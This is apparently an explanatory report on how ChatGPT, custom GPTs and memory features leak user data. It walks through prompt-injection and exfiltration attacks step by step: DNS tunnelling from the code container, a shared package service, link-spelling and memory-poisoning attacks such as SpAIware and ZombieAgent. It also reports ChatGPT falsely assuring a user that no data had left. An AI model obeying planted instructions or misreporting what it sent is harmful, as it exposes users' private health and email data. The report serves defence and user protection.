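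OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT automatically loads an address, it checks whether the crawler has recorded that exact address. If so, ChatGPT can open the page or display the image. Otherwise, it tries a different site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation.

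An address that existed independently of a conversation is unlikely to contain private data from it. A public leaflet about cholesterol would therefore pass the test, but an image address ending in the patient's name and HIV result would fail because the model had just made it up. The test would probably also have stopped the original Thief, since no crawler would have found an address containing the victim's password.

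There are two exceptions. ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to websites that have asked OpenAI not to catalogue them, according to the company's help page. Rehberger believes ChatGPT treats an address the user types into a message as safe for the rest of that chat.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the check, now called Safe Url, as a backup to the model's own training. The company says most attempts to steal data from conversations fail because the model refuses. But one attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing, so refusals alone are not enough. When an attack fools the model, Safe Url either shows the user what information would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. OpenAI also uses it in Atlas, its web browser, and in Deep Research, a feature that reads many sources to write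 a report.

### What the test leaves open

An attacker can still publish a set of harmless pages, wait for the crawler to find them, and have ChatGPT spell out data by visiting them. OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its technical paper on the design, according to Rehberger. He adds that anyone with a fairly large blog probably has 36 suitable addresses already indexed. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack that used ready-made links in this way. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in mid-December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

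Anthropic's Claude had a comparable weakness. Its browsing tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul exploited those links with a website that claimed Claude had to find its user's profile letter by letter. By following the links, Claude revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetched, which made it safer but less useful.

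Rehberger suggests that OpenAI could stop ChatGPT from visiting the same address twice in one session, or save each page for a few minutes so that a repeat visit sends no new request. Either change would make it harder to spell out a long text, but a single visit could still reveal whether the HIV test was positive.

The warning also depends on the user's judgement. Someone who wants to book an appointment may expect the clinic's link to contain a postcode and not notice a test result further along in the address. OpenAI says the check does not make a page's content trustworthy or stop a site from deceiving its visitors. A link can be public and contain no private data but still lead to a page that asks for a password.

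The check works only where OpenAI has applied it. Rehberger says that the Mac and iPhone apps once lacked url_safe, and he warns that developers of new features may not know to use it. Users who want stricter protection can turn on Lockdown Mode, which limits images and browsing.

When a user's browser loads an image, it reveals information about the user even if the image's address contains no private text. Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published in May 2026, found that ChatGPT still automatically loaded images planted in web pages it summarised. The researchers did not put conversation data in the addresses, so their result doesn't contradict OpenAI's narrower claim. But the image's server received the user's network address, browser details and the exact time of the answer. Permiso says this could be enough to confirm that a particular person had read a particular page through ChatGPT. OpenAI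 marked the report as a duplicate of an earlier one, and Permiso's account does not mention a fix.

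## Leaks through the code environment

OpenAI tried to prevent data leaks from ChatGPT's code environment by blocking its internet connections. In 2026, researchers at the security company Check Point reported two ways around this block. A dishonest GPT builder could have used either one, and the researchers built a custom GPT to demonstrate the first.

### What the container can read and reach

To chart the patient's cholesterol over several years, the model writes a short program and runs it in the code environment's container, where the program can read the uploaded lab reports. The model can also copy text from the conversation into the program, so the container may hold details the patient typed but never uploaded, such as the mention of chest pains.

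In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, Willison (2026) found that the container could run programs in about a dozen languages, even with a free account. It could not make ordinary requests to outside servers, but it could still receive files. An action can put files on a disk that the container reads, and Willison's *pip install GPT* (2024) describes a GPT that used this to install software the container couldn't download directly.

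By January 2026, ChatGPT also had a tool that downloaded files from the web into the container. Willison tried to make it open an address with extra text at the end, which could have carried private data. The tool blocked the address because it had not appeared in the conversation. Willison thought the tool was safe but wondered whether a determined security researcher could get around its protections.

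The container could also install packages, which are ready-made software that programs rely on. It got them from an internal OpenAI service, and its settings included a username and password for that service.

In May 2024, OpenAI fixed a problem with isolation between GPTs. According to Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Lack of Isolation between Code Interpreter sessions of GPTs*, each user had a separate container, but all the GPTs a person used shared it. A GPT for playing games could therefore have read a lab report the same person had given to a health assistant.

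### A leak through domain lookups

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026) described a gap in the container's isolation. Programs in the container couldn't connect to outside websites but could still look up the sites' addresses.

Computers use the domain name system (DNS) to turn a name such as clinic.example into the numerical address of a server. A lookup can carry data even if no connection follows:

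1. A program in the container looks up a name that ends in a domain the attacker owns. The first part of the name is a piece of the patient's data in coded form.
2. The lookup server can't answer by itself, so it passes the question on.
3. The question reaches the server responsible for the attacker's domain, which the attacker controls.
4. The attacker reads the name in that server's records and decodes the first part.

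Security specialists call this DNS tunnelling. Blocking web connections doesn't stop it, because the container never connects to the attacker's server. Normal DNS lookups carry the data there instead.

The attacker's server could also send short commands back through the same channel, and a program in the container could run them and return the results. The researchers used this to open a remote shell, which let them control the container from outside. Their commands bypassed the model's safety checks, and the results never appeared in the chat.

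An attacker could start the leak by persuading someone to paste a prompt into ChatGPT. Check Point Research suggests that the attacker could present it as a productivity tip or a trick for unlocking paid features. People expect such a trick to look strange, so they might not question a long block of unreadable text. Once they paste it, every new message in the conversation could leak.

A custom GPT made this easier, because the builder could put the malicious text in its instructions or files. The user only had to open the GPT and use it normally. The builder had to switch on the code environment, but this wouldn't have looked suspicious, because about two-thirds of the GPTs with knowledge files that Shen and colleagues tested had it on.

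### The "personal doctor" GPT

Check Point Research built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. In a demonstration, a user uploaded a PDF of lab results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms and asked for help understanding the results. The GPT read the document and gave the user a medical assessment, while the attacker's server received the assessment and the patient's identity.

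The user saw no approval prompt because the data left through a program in the container, not through an action. Check Point Research explains that the model treated the container as unable to send data out, so it didn't flag the lookups as a transfer that needed the user's consent.

The user then asked whether the uploaded data had been sent anywhere. ChatGPT confidently answered that it had not and that the file was stored only in a secure internal location. The PDF itself may well have stayed there, but the patient's name from the PDF was already on the attacker's server.

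The assessment may also be more useful to a thief than the document, because blood values take some knowledge to interpret and the model had already interpreted them. The same method could turn a long contract into a summary of its terms, or bank statements into a conclusion about someone's debts.

When Check Point Research reported the problem, OpenAI said it had already found the underlying flaw internally. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before Check Point published its report. In *ChatGPT 5.6 uses the offline Python/shell sandbox to do HTTP requests*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user later complained that the container could not look up an outside website. The container should behave this way after the fix, though one failed lookup is not a thorough test.

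The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw maliciously, but victims would have had little reason to suspect a leak. OpenAI would be better able to find past attacks if it kept records of the lookups.

### How much a domain name can carry

The standard for domain names allows up to 63 characters between dots and 255 bytes for the whole name, or about 253 visible characters. If the attacker's domain, the dots and a number that keeps the pieces in order take up 53 of them, 200 characters are left for data.

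Domain names don't distinguish between capital and small letters, so a simple code might use 32 different characters, which carry 5 bits each. A lookup with 200 of these characters can therefore carry 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is enough for 125 characters of plain English text.

The line "Anna Example, born 3 May 1984, high cholesterol, HIV positive" has 61 characters, so it would easily fit in one lookup. The table shows how the number of lookups grows with the amount of data. It assumes ten lookups a second for illustration, because Check Point Research did not publish a speed.

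| Data | Size | Lookups | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, date of birth and two findings | 61 bytes | 1 | Under a second |
| A one-page medical assessment | 2,500 bytes | 20 | 2 seconds |
| A scanned lab report | 5 MB | 40,000 | More than an hour |
| A very large file | 512 MB | About 4.1 million | Nearly five days |

Stealing the large file this way would be impractical. The conversation would probably end long before the transfer did, and tens of thousands of strange lookups would be easy to notice.

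But the attacker doesn't need the whole file. The model can read it inside ChatGPT and send out only the important facts, so a slow channel gives much less protection.

### A package service that accounts shared

Check Point's second finding involved the service that supplied packages to the containers. Check Point Research's *AI Research* page lists the report as *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, by Alexey Bukhteyev, dated 8 September 2026.

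OpenAI kept the containers of different accounts apart, so a program in one could not contact a program in another. But all the containers could reach the same internal package service, which ran on Artifactory. Divya (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* that the containers' credentials let a program fetch packages, attach text to a stored file, and read text that other programs had attached.

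The researchers wrote text into labels on a software package from one account's container and read it from another account's container moments later. If the data was too long to write in one piece, they split it up and reassembled it at the other end, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. Two people who had never shared anything could therefore exchange messages this way.

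An attacker still had to get the victim's ChatGPT to look at those labels. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to plant the necessary instruction: in a prompt that the victim pastes, in a shared conversation that the victim opens, or in the configuration of a custom GPT. The attack then went as follows:

1. The attacker used their own ChatGPT account to leave a command in the package service.
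2. The victim sent an ordinary message in the conversation with the planted instruction.
3. ChatGPT answered the message, but it also fetched the attacker's command and carried it out with the victim's permissions.
4. ChatGPT put the result in the package service, where the attacker's account collected it.

In the demonstration, the victim had connected Gmail to ChatGPT and asked for something unrelated to email. ChatGPT retrieved data from the victim's mailbox and passed it to the attacker while giving a normal answer. The attacker didn't need the victim's password or a server to receive the data.

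The only visible sign was a small "Talked to Gmail" label. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that ChatGPT added the label only after it had read the mailbox, so the victim could not use it to stop the attack. The label also showed only where ChatGPT had obtained data, not where the data went next.

This method would have made a malicious GPT harder to judge from its instructions. The instructions would have told the model to check a package service for tasks, which is odd, but the tasks would have been stored elsewhere. The attacker could have asked for lab results one day and emails the next without editing the GPT.

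### What a custom GPT would have needed

A dishonest builder could have set up part of this attack without help by switching on the code environment and writing the planted instruction. The attack also required the user to send a message, the model to follow the instruction, and the session to have access to something worth stealing.

The last condition makes the Gmail demonstration less alarming for public custom GPTs. A custom GPT would probably have needed the Gmail app to reach a mailbox, and using apps can prevent a builder from sharing a GPT publicly. A GPT shared within a company would have been a more likely way to reach employees' email.

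But the attack didn't depend on Gmail. Divya writes that it could also have exposed uploaded files, chat history, and data from connected services such as Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and GitHub. A malicious health assistant would already have had the patient's lab report.

The evidence involving custom GPTs is weaker here than for the domain lookups, which Check Point Research demonstrated with a personal doctor it built and ran as a custom GPT. Press accounts of the September research list custom GPTs as one way to deliver the instruction, but in the example they describe, the victim opens a shared conversation.

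eSecurity Planet recommends ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app performs an action. This might have given the victim a chance to refuse the Gmail request. It would not have protected the lab report, because the patient had already uploaded it and ChatGPT didn't need an app to read it.

OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the package service involved, and the channel had stopped working by the time Check Point finished its report. According to news.baeke.info (2026), ordinary ChatGPT could no longer install packages by the end of August, possibly because OpenAI had removed this service.

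medianet also reports Check Point's statement that the same internal service was behind the compromise of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Check Point says it had demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to that incident. None of the coverage describes an attacker using the service to steal a ChatGPT user's email.

### Isolation, credentials and monitoring

Both attacks worked because OpenAI had assumed that data could not leave the container. It put approval prompts on actions, where it expected data to leave, but not on domain lookups or labels in a package service. In the March attack, the model's behavior reflected the same assumption, so it did not refuse the transfer. Other features can have similar gaps. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's HTML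 preview, since patched, that let data out even in Lockdown Mode.

A container is isolated only if every service it can reach is also safe. One remedy for the lookup leak is to let containers look up only the few names they need. The package service could have given each account a separate space or blocked containers from writing to it. Destroying a container after each conversation would not have stopped the leak through the package service, because the stolen data had already left the container.

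Some containers need internet access. *Responses API Outage*, a bug report on OpenAI's forum, mentions a setting that lets developers list the domains their containers may contact. Such a list should restrict DNS lookups as well as connections, because data could otherwise still leak through the domain names being looked up.

ChatGPT Work, a version for paying subscribers, has a code environment with internet access, according to news.baeke.info. This lets it download whole software projects, but it also means the container can't be relied on to keep data in. The ordinary container blocks connections, but that block doesn't protect Work users.

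Internal credentials need limits as well. The username Willison found in the container's settings, "reader", suggests an account meant only for fetching packages. If Check Point used the same account, that account had much more power than its name implies. A program in the container can read the password, so OpenAI should assume that an attacker can use it and that a hijacked model will do anything the account permits. Divya likewise recommends giving each credential only the access it needs.

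A company monitoring its own network would probably have missed both leaks, because the employee's computer exchanged normal, encrypted traffic with ChatGPT and the data leaked from OpenAI's side.

OpenAI could have looked for long, unusual names in the March lookups. A transfer of 40,000 lookups would stand out, but the single lookup that carries a person's name and an HIV result might not. Blocking unnecessary lookups is therefore better than relying on spotting the bad ones.

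Check Point's September attack would have been harder to see in network traffic than ShadowLeak, which eSecurity Planet compares it with. In ShadowLeak, an attack from September 2025, hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature send data from a Gmail inbox to an attacker's server, and traffic to that outside server could be noticed. Check Point's attack moved data from one ChatGPT account to another through a service that both were allowed to use. To detect it, OpenAI would have had to check the service's own records and ask why a container was writing labels on packages.

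### Why ChatGPT's denial is not evidence

When the user of the personal doctor asked where the data had gone, ChatGPT had no reliable way to find out. A model generates its answer from its training and the text in its context, without inspecting the network. If that text describes the container as cut off from the internet, its answer will probably be that the data stayed inside, whether or not it did.

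The denial may therefore have been a mistake rather than a lie, but it was just as misleading. A dishonest builder could also tell a GPT to deny any transfer, and the user could not tell the difference. If ChatGPT says it did send data somewhere, the user should look into it, but that answer could be wrong too.

Willison recommends opening ChatGPT's Activity panel, which shows the commands it ran and their output. This record is better evidence than the model's answer, which can describe running a program that never ran. The model can't fake the entries in the panel.

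Even so, a clean-looking panel doesn't prove that no data got out. Few patients would recognise a domain lookup in a program that draws a chart, and the commands that Check Point sent through its remote shell never appeared in the conversation. The records most likely to settle the question are on OpenAI's servers, where users can't see them. The patient can protect the data better before the upload, by removing the name, the date of birth and the HIV result from the report, since the assistant can explain a cholesterol value without them.

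## Memory and what carries over between conversations

Removing an HIV result from a lab report helps only if the assistant can't get it another way. ChatGPT can save facts about its users, so it may already have the result from a conversation months ago. A custom GPT can't use those saved facts, but the outside server it contacts can keep its own records, which the patient can't find or delete in ChatGPT.

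### Four kinds of memory

The word "memory" can refer to four different things here, and different people control them.

| Kind | What it contains | Who controls it | Can a custom GPT use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Messages, files and server replies in the open chat | The user and OpenAI | Yes |
| ChatGPT's memory | Saved memories and details from past chats | The user and OpenAI | No |
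| Custom instructions | The user's own standing requests to ChatGPT | The user and OpenAI | No |
| Endpoint records | Whatever actions have sent to the server | The endpoint operator | Only if the server sends them back |

ChatGPT's own memory now draws on much more information than it did at launch. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, saved memories launched in April 2024 as notes that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, usually after a clear cue such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025, ChatGPT also began using past chats. A June 2026 update uses a background process that combines details from many conversations and revises them over time. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* adds that memory can also use saved files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.

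Tenable found that ChatGPT added a user's saved memories to the system instructions that the model reads before the conversation. The model therefore receives these memories in the same stream of text as the user's question and any web page it has opened.

### The rule for custom GPTs

OpenAI does not let custom GPTs use saved memory, custom instructions or previous conversations. Suppose the patient told ordinary ChatGPT about the HIV test in March, then opens the health assistant in a new chat in December. The assistant has no access to the March conversation, so even a malicious builder can't make it send the result to a server. The builder can get only what the patient types or uploads in the December chat.

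The rule should also keep some attacks from spreading. An instruction that an attacker has planted in the user's saved memory shouldn't reach the health assistant. If a malicious web page hijacks the health assistant, the hijacking should end with that conversation.

In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI announced that each GPT would have its own memory, which builders could enable but not read. Under that plan, a GPT that recommended books could have remembered a user's favourite genres, but under the current rule it has to ask again in every new chat.

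The rule limits what a GPT can use, but OpenAI doesn't say whether ordinary ChatGPT can later draw on a conversation with a GPT. OpenAI's memory page lists past chats as a source without excluding chats with GPTs. The rule also applies only to custom GPTs, so it doesn't establish whether skills in the new plugins run alongside memory.

### Bringing a GPT into an existing chat

On the ChatGPT website, a user can type @ in a conversation to bring in a GPT, which then receives the next message. OpenAI says the conversation "keeps its current context". The phone apps don't offer this shortcut.

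Suppose the patient has been asking ordinary ChatGPT about a divorce and HIV treatment, then uses @ to bring in the health assistant and asks it to book a cholesterol check. The assistant now has the earlier discussion as context and could put any of it in the booking action's "reason" field. A malicious builder could instruct it to do so.

Saved memories can get into the conversation the same way. If ordinary ChatGPT remembered the patient's HIV medication and mentioned it while suggesting a diet, the health assistant would receive that answer as part of the context, without using the memory feature. Opening a GPT in a new chat is safer, though the user has to explain the question again.

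### What an outside server can remember

When a GPT starts a new conversation, an outside service it connects to may still have data about the user from earlier ones, because the service can keep every request it receives. If a user searches for a heart specialist through a booking service in March and makes an appointment at an HIV clinic in June, the service's records start to form a medical history.

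To put that history together, the service has to recognise the patient, which is easy if the patient signs in. In *Custom GPTs Actions / Sessions / Role authorization (not API Key)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer explains that the server can read a user's ID from the sign-in token and return that person's data. The developer also describes a weaker alternative, in which the GPT asks each user for a secret code and sends it with every request.

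Even if the patient doesn't sign in, OpenAI's 24-hour user ID may link their visits on the same day. In *Is 'openai-ephemeral-user-id' unique per Custom GPT?*, a developer found that the ID stayed the same across different chats with one GPT. An email address in one of the action's fields could identify the patient for years.

Developers often have good reasons to recognise returning users. The person who asked for an identifier in *Consistent conversation id in a header?* wanted a plugin to remember earlier exchanges with people who hadn't signed in, so that it could be more useful to them. The booking service might also store a patient's preferred doctor. If it sends that preference back to ChatGPT, the health assistant will seem to remember the patient, even though it has no memory under OpenAI's rule.

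### Why memory is useful to an attacker

With memory on, an attacker can steal information from past conversations as well as the current one. If a user asks about holidays and a malicious web page hijacks ChatGPT, the attacker could get health details from a conversation the year before. In August 2025, Rehberger showed on Embrace The Red that information from a user's past chats was in the text the model read, so an attacker could use a malicious document to make ChatGPT leak it.

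Other assistants have the same problem. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) explains that Claude added a summary of recent conversations to every new chat and could search the user's full history. The personal details that Paul's website got Claude to spell out came from this memory.

Users may not know how much ChatGPT has stored. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined data that 80 regular users had requested under European privacy law and donated. ChatGPT had created 96% of the 2,050 saved memories in the data without a detectable request to remember or change something.

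About 28% of the memories contained personal data, and 35% of participants had health information stored. OpenAI says it steers ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless the user asks it to. These percentages are rough because GPT-4o labeled the memories, and its labels matched human reviewers' labels only 74% of the time. They also cover only saved memories, not what ChatGPT learns from past chats.

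Memory can also keep an attack going. A planted instruction normally affects only the conversation in which ChatGPT reads it. If ChatGPT saves the instruction as a memory, the instruction can affect every later chat, even after the user has closed the malicious page that contained it.

Researchers have demonstrated this kind of persistence several times since 2023. The demonstrations below all involved ordinary ChatGPT, and the most recent also involved its connected apps. None involved memory inside a custom GPT.

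### The custom-instructions demonstration

Rehberger's first demonstration, in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, dates from 2023, before ChatGPT had saved memories. It used custom instructions, which ChatGPT adds to every conversation. An attacker who could change the victim's settings could add their own instruction. Rehberger compares this to an intruder setting up a forwarding rule in someone's email account.

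The planted text was an instruction for ChatGPT to end each answer with an image whose address contained a brief summary of the exchange. The leak would have continued in every new chat until someone removed the instruction.

The attack was of limited use because someone who can change a user's settings can probably already read their chats. But the instruction could have kept leaking data after the attacker lost access. A victim who changed their password, for example, might not have thought to check their custom instructions.

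OpenAI had not fixed the image flaw when Rehberger wrote the post. In December 2023, it introduced an address check that made this route harder to use.

### SpAIware

With saved memory, an attacker no longer needed access to the victim's settings. In May 2024, Rehberger told OpenAI that a malicious web page could make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI closed the report, calling it a model safety issue and not a security concern.

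The following month, he sent OpenAI a demonstration that used a false memory to steal data. He described it in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. It worked in ChatGPT's Mac app as follows:

1. The victim asked ChatGPT to look at a malicious web page. A document could have served the same purpose.
2. Text on the page made ChatGPT save a memory that told it to send out the user's future conversations.
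3. ChatGPT read that memory at the start of every new chat.
4. It added an invisible image to each answer, and the image's address carried the user's message and ChatGPT's reply to Rehberger's server.

The images loaded because the Mac app lacked the address check that already protected the website. The web page's text stopped working in July, but Rehberger soon found another version that worked.

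OpenAI's September 2024 fix to the Mac app stopped the images from sending out data, but a web page or document could still plant a memory. Rehberger therefore advised users to review their saved memories regularly and delete any that looked wrong.

ChatGPT did warn users with a "Memory updated" notice, which they could click to see the change. In an earlier post, Embrace The Red described this notice as the main sign that something unwanted might have happened. But ChatGPT also saved harmless memories without being asked, so many people had probably learned to ignore the notice.

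Memory was still open to this kind of attack in 2025. Tenable demonstrated it on GPT-4o, again starting with a malicious web page. ChatGPT saved a memory that the user wanted private information in every answer, then leaked that information through Bing's redirecting links. The leak could continue across conversations and for days.

### ZombieAgent

In January 2026, Radware published an attack called ZombieAgent. It combined memory with connected apps, which let ChatGPT read sources such as the user's email. The simplest version needed only an email with malicious instructions hidden in it. When the user asked ChatGPT to do something in Gmail, ChatGPT read the email and followed the instructions.

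Zvika Babo, the Radware researcher who found the attack, had to get past two OpenAI protections to make it last. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat after it had used a connected app, and it would not open an attacker's links if they came from memory. But Radware found that ChatGPT could still read memory first and use an app afterwards. The attacker could also keep the links in an email and store only a reminder in memory to read that email.

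The lasting version of the attack started with a file:

1. The victim shared the attacker's file with ChatGPT, and instructions in the file added two rules to memory.
2. One rule told ChatGPT to look for an email with a particular subject, and follow it, every time the user sent a message. The other told it to save any sensitive information the user shared.
3. The email contained ready-made links, which ChatGPT opened one by one to spell out private data.
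4. Only then did ChatGPT answer the user.

The attacker used memory both to keep the attack going and to collect more data to steal. They could probably also have changed the task by sending another email with the same subject, without altering the victim's memory again.

Babo also showed that an attacker could change a medical history stored in memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. A patient could therefore be hurt even if no data leaked.

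Radware reported the problem on 26 September 2025 and three days later sent an improved version of the attack, which it says worked every time. OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December, almost 12 weeks after the first report. According to Briefly's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, ChatGPT stopped opening links from emails unless they appeared in a well-known public index or the user had provided them.

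Like the SpAIware fix, this one blocked the route by which data left ChatGPT. Neither Radware nor Briefly reports that OpenAI stopped files from changing memory. Custom GPTs don't use saved memory, so a patient who had shared the malicious file could still have used the health assistant in a new chat without triggering the planted rules. The rules would have taken effect again when the patient returned to ordinary ChatGPT.

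### False facts in memory

Blocking suspicious links doesn't help if the user sends the data to the attacker by mistake. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an attack called GhostWriter, in which the attacker sends an email saying that a colleague's address has changed. An AI agent stores the new address. When the user later asks it to email the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

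Nothing in the later conversation looks like an attack, because the user asked the agent to send an email and the agent used an ordinary email feature. An approval prompt that showed the address might help, but only if the user remembered the correct one.

Defences against planted memories have so far been incomplete. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) tested whether outside content could secretly change the memory of personal AI agents. The attack succeeded at least some of the time with every model and agent framework tested. Warnings in the agent's instructions, filters on memory and labels on outside content all reduced the success rate, but none brought it to zero.

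These results concern agents with long-term memory, so they don't apply directly to custom GPTs. They are more relevant to ordinary ChatGPT, whose memory can now draw on Gmail. In late 2025, OpenAI was still trying to keep memory and connected apps separate within a chat. OpenAI doesn't explain on its current memory page how it prevents a malicious email from influencing what ChatGPT remembers.

### Checking memory and using temporary chats

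Users can review what ChatGPT remembers under Personalization in its settings. Depending on their version, they will see a list of saved memories or a summary they can correct. OpenAI says the summary may leave things out, so memory could contain something harmful that the summary doesn't show. ChatGPT may also list the sources of a personalised answer below it, but this list can be incomplete too.

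According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a temporary chat creates no new memories unless the user later saves it, which turns it into a regular chat. Users must choose between two versions before they send the first message. The personalised version can use memory, custom instructions and plugins, while the unpersonalised version uses none of them.

This choice makes some older advice out of date. In 2024, temporary chats didn't use memory at all, so Rehberger could recommend them without qualification. Someone opening an untrusted document today should choose the unpersonalised version, because a hijacked model could still draw on existing memories in the personalised one.

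Temporary chats also work with custom GPTs. The patient could use one with the health assistant to keep the conversation out of ChatGPT's history and memory, but the assistant's action could still send the same data to the booking service.

Lockdown Mode reduces the ways data can leave, but OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* says the setting doesn't change memory. An instruction planted in memory could therefore remain and take effect when the user turns the setting off.

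### What deletion cannot reach

Information can exist in several places at once, and deleting it from one doesn't remove it from the others.

| What the user does | What can remain |
|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | Saved memories from that chat and separately saved files |
| Deletes a saved memory | The chat it came from, and OpenAI's log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days |
| Chooses "Don't mention this again" | The information itself |
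| Turns memory off | Past chats, which ChatGPT may use to create new memories if the user turns it back on |
| Disconnects Gmail | Past conversations that used the user's emails |

To remove a saved fact about the HIV test, the patient has to delete the memory, the chat where it first came up, and any copy of the lab report saved in ChatGPT's file library. Someone who finds a planted memory should also delete the chat and file that introduced it, since ChatGPT might otherwise pick it up from them again.

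OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that the company schedules deleted chats for permanent deletion within 30 days, except for chats it has already separated from the user's identity and data it must keep for security or legal reasons. For example, a court order during The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI required the company to keep some chats that users had deleted.

If an action has sent the lab report to the booking service, the service will still have its copy even if the patient deletes the chat, clears ChatGPT's memory and closes the account. OpenAI warns that even when data comes from a temporary chat, the recipient may keep it for more than 30 days and use it for other purposes.

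The patient would have to ask the service to delete the data. The European law that let Dash's participants get their ChatGPT data also gives people the right to see what other companies hold about them. An honest booking service should respond to such a request, but a criminal who built the health assistant to collect lab reports would probably ignore it.

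## Limits on where data may be sent

A patient can't force a dishonest booking service to delete a lab report, so it is safer to stop ChatGPT from sending it. Company administrators can limit which servers a custom GPT contacts, and Lockdown Mode turns off many features that can send data out. Researchers have also built systems that check each piece of data before it leaves. Most of these protections assume that the attacker is an outsider, so they work less well when the custom GPT's builder is dishonest.

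### Workspace controls for custom GPTs

Suppose an employee at a hospital that uses ChatGPT Enterprise has built a version of the health assistant for the staff. The hospital's administrators can decide who may create or edit GPTs and how widely people can share them. They can also choose whether staff may use any third-party GPT, only those a workspace owner has approved, or none. These permissions can differ by role, so the hospital could limit doctors to approved GPTs while its security team tests others.

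The settings for apps and actions apply to the whole workspace. If a hospital's billing team needs an action that contacts a payment service, the hospital has to allow that service for every GPT its staff build, including a health assistant.

Workspace owners control actions through the domain allowlist. An empty list blocks all actions. Otherwise, an action can contact servers on the listed domains and their subdomains. ChatGPT may reject an action that uses any other domain until someone changes or removes the action.

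The subdomain rule can allow data to be sent to unrelated parties. Suppose the booking service rents its server from a hosting company, which gives each customer a subdomain of hosting.example. If an administrator adds the hosting company's domain instead of the booking service's own subdomain, the rule also allows the other customers' subdomains.

| Server | Who runs it | If the list has hosting.example | If the list has booking.hosting.example |
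|---|---|---|---|
| booking.hosting.example | The booking service | Allowed | Allowed |
| test.booking.hosting.example | The booking service | Allowed | Allowed |
| collector.hosting.example | A stranger with an account at the same company | Allowed | Blocked |
| collector.example | A stranger | Blocked | Blocked |

With the broader entry, anyone who rents a server from the hosting company can receive data from the hospital's GPTs if a builder points an action at that server. Rehberger exploited the same weakness in ChatGPT's image check by renting storage on windows.net. The narrower entry solves the problem here, but it wouldn't help if the hosting company kept all its customers on one domain and separated them only by the rest of the address, because the list works by domain.

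The hospital's list of where actions may send data covers only GPTs created in its workspace, so it doesn't apply when a doctor opens a publicly available health assistant. The setting that turns off apps doesn't apply to third-party GPTs either. The hospital therefore has to decide whether to allow the public GPT at all, and approving it means trusting its builder's choice of servers.

The allowlist also doesn't check what an action sends, so an approved booking service can receive an HIV result as well as a postcode. The list applies only to actions, so it wouldn't have stopped the leaks through images or the code environment.

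Other workspace features help administrators find problems. Investigators can look for past leaks in the Compliance Platform's records, and a colleague with permission to view a GPT's settings can inspect its configuration. If the builder leaves the hospital, a workspace owner receives the GPT for review, but the former employee may still run the server that its action contacts.

Microsoft's data policies for Copilot Studio also limit which services an agent can combine. Administrators sort connectors, which link agents to outside services, into business, non-business and blocked groups. An agent can't use business and non-business connectors together. A hospital could put its patient records in the first group and a public price-comparison service in the second, and no agent could pass data from one to the other. OpenAI's allowlist has no such rule, so one GPT can use any two services on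 the list. Microsoft's approach still depends on careful sorting, because connectors in the same group can share data.

Most workspaces will stop needing OpenAI's controls for GPTs when OpenAI retires custom GPTs in December. FedRAMP workspaces and those with an approved deferral have until 11 February 2027. Plugins have their own permissions.

### What Lockdown Mode turns off

Lockdown Mode limits ChatGPT's features instead of the servers it can contact. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the company launched it in February for Enterprise and several other organisational plans, then began extending it to personal and small-business accounts in June. OpenAI designed this optional setting for people at high risk of attack, such as executives and security teams, and says most users don't need it.

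OpenAI describes the restrictions as deterministic, meaning that fixed rules enforce them instead of a model deciding case by case. Willison (2026) considers this crucial because a devious enough attack can also fool a model that is checking for attacks. Willison adds that the existence of Lockdown Mode implies ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect data from a determined attacker.

OpenAI lists these effects on its current help page:

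| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only saved copies of pages, which may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, but users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep Research | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks online | Off |
| Canvas, the workspace for documents and code | Users can't give its code access to the network |
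| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but can use files that the user uploads |
| Memory, file uploads, conversation sharing and use of chats for training | No change |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant | No change to its network access |

Saved copies help because ChatGPT can read them without contacting the page's server, so the request never leaves OpenAI's network. This also stops attackers who encode data as visits to a set of ready-made pages, because the visits never reach their servers.

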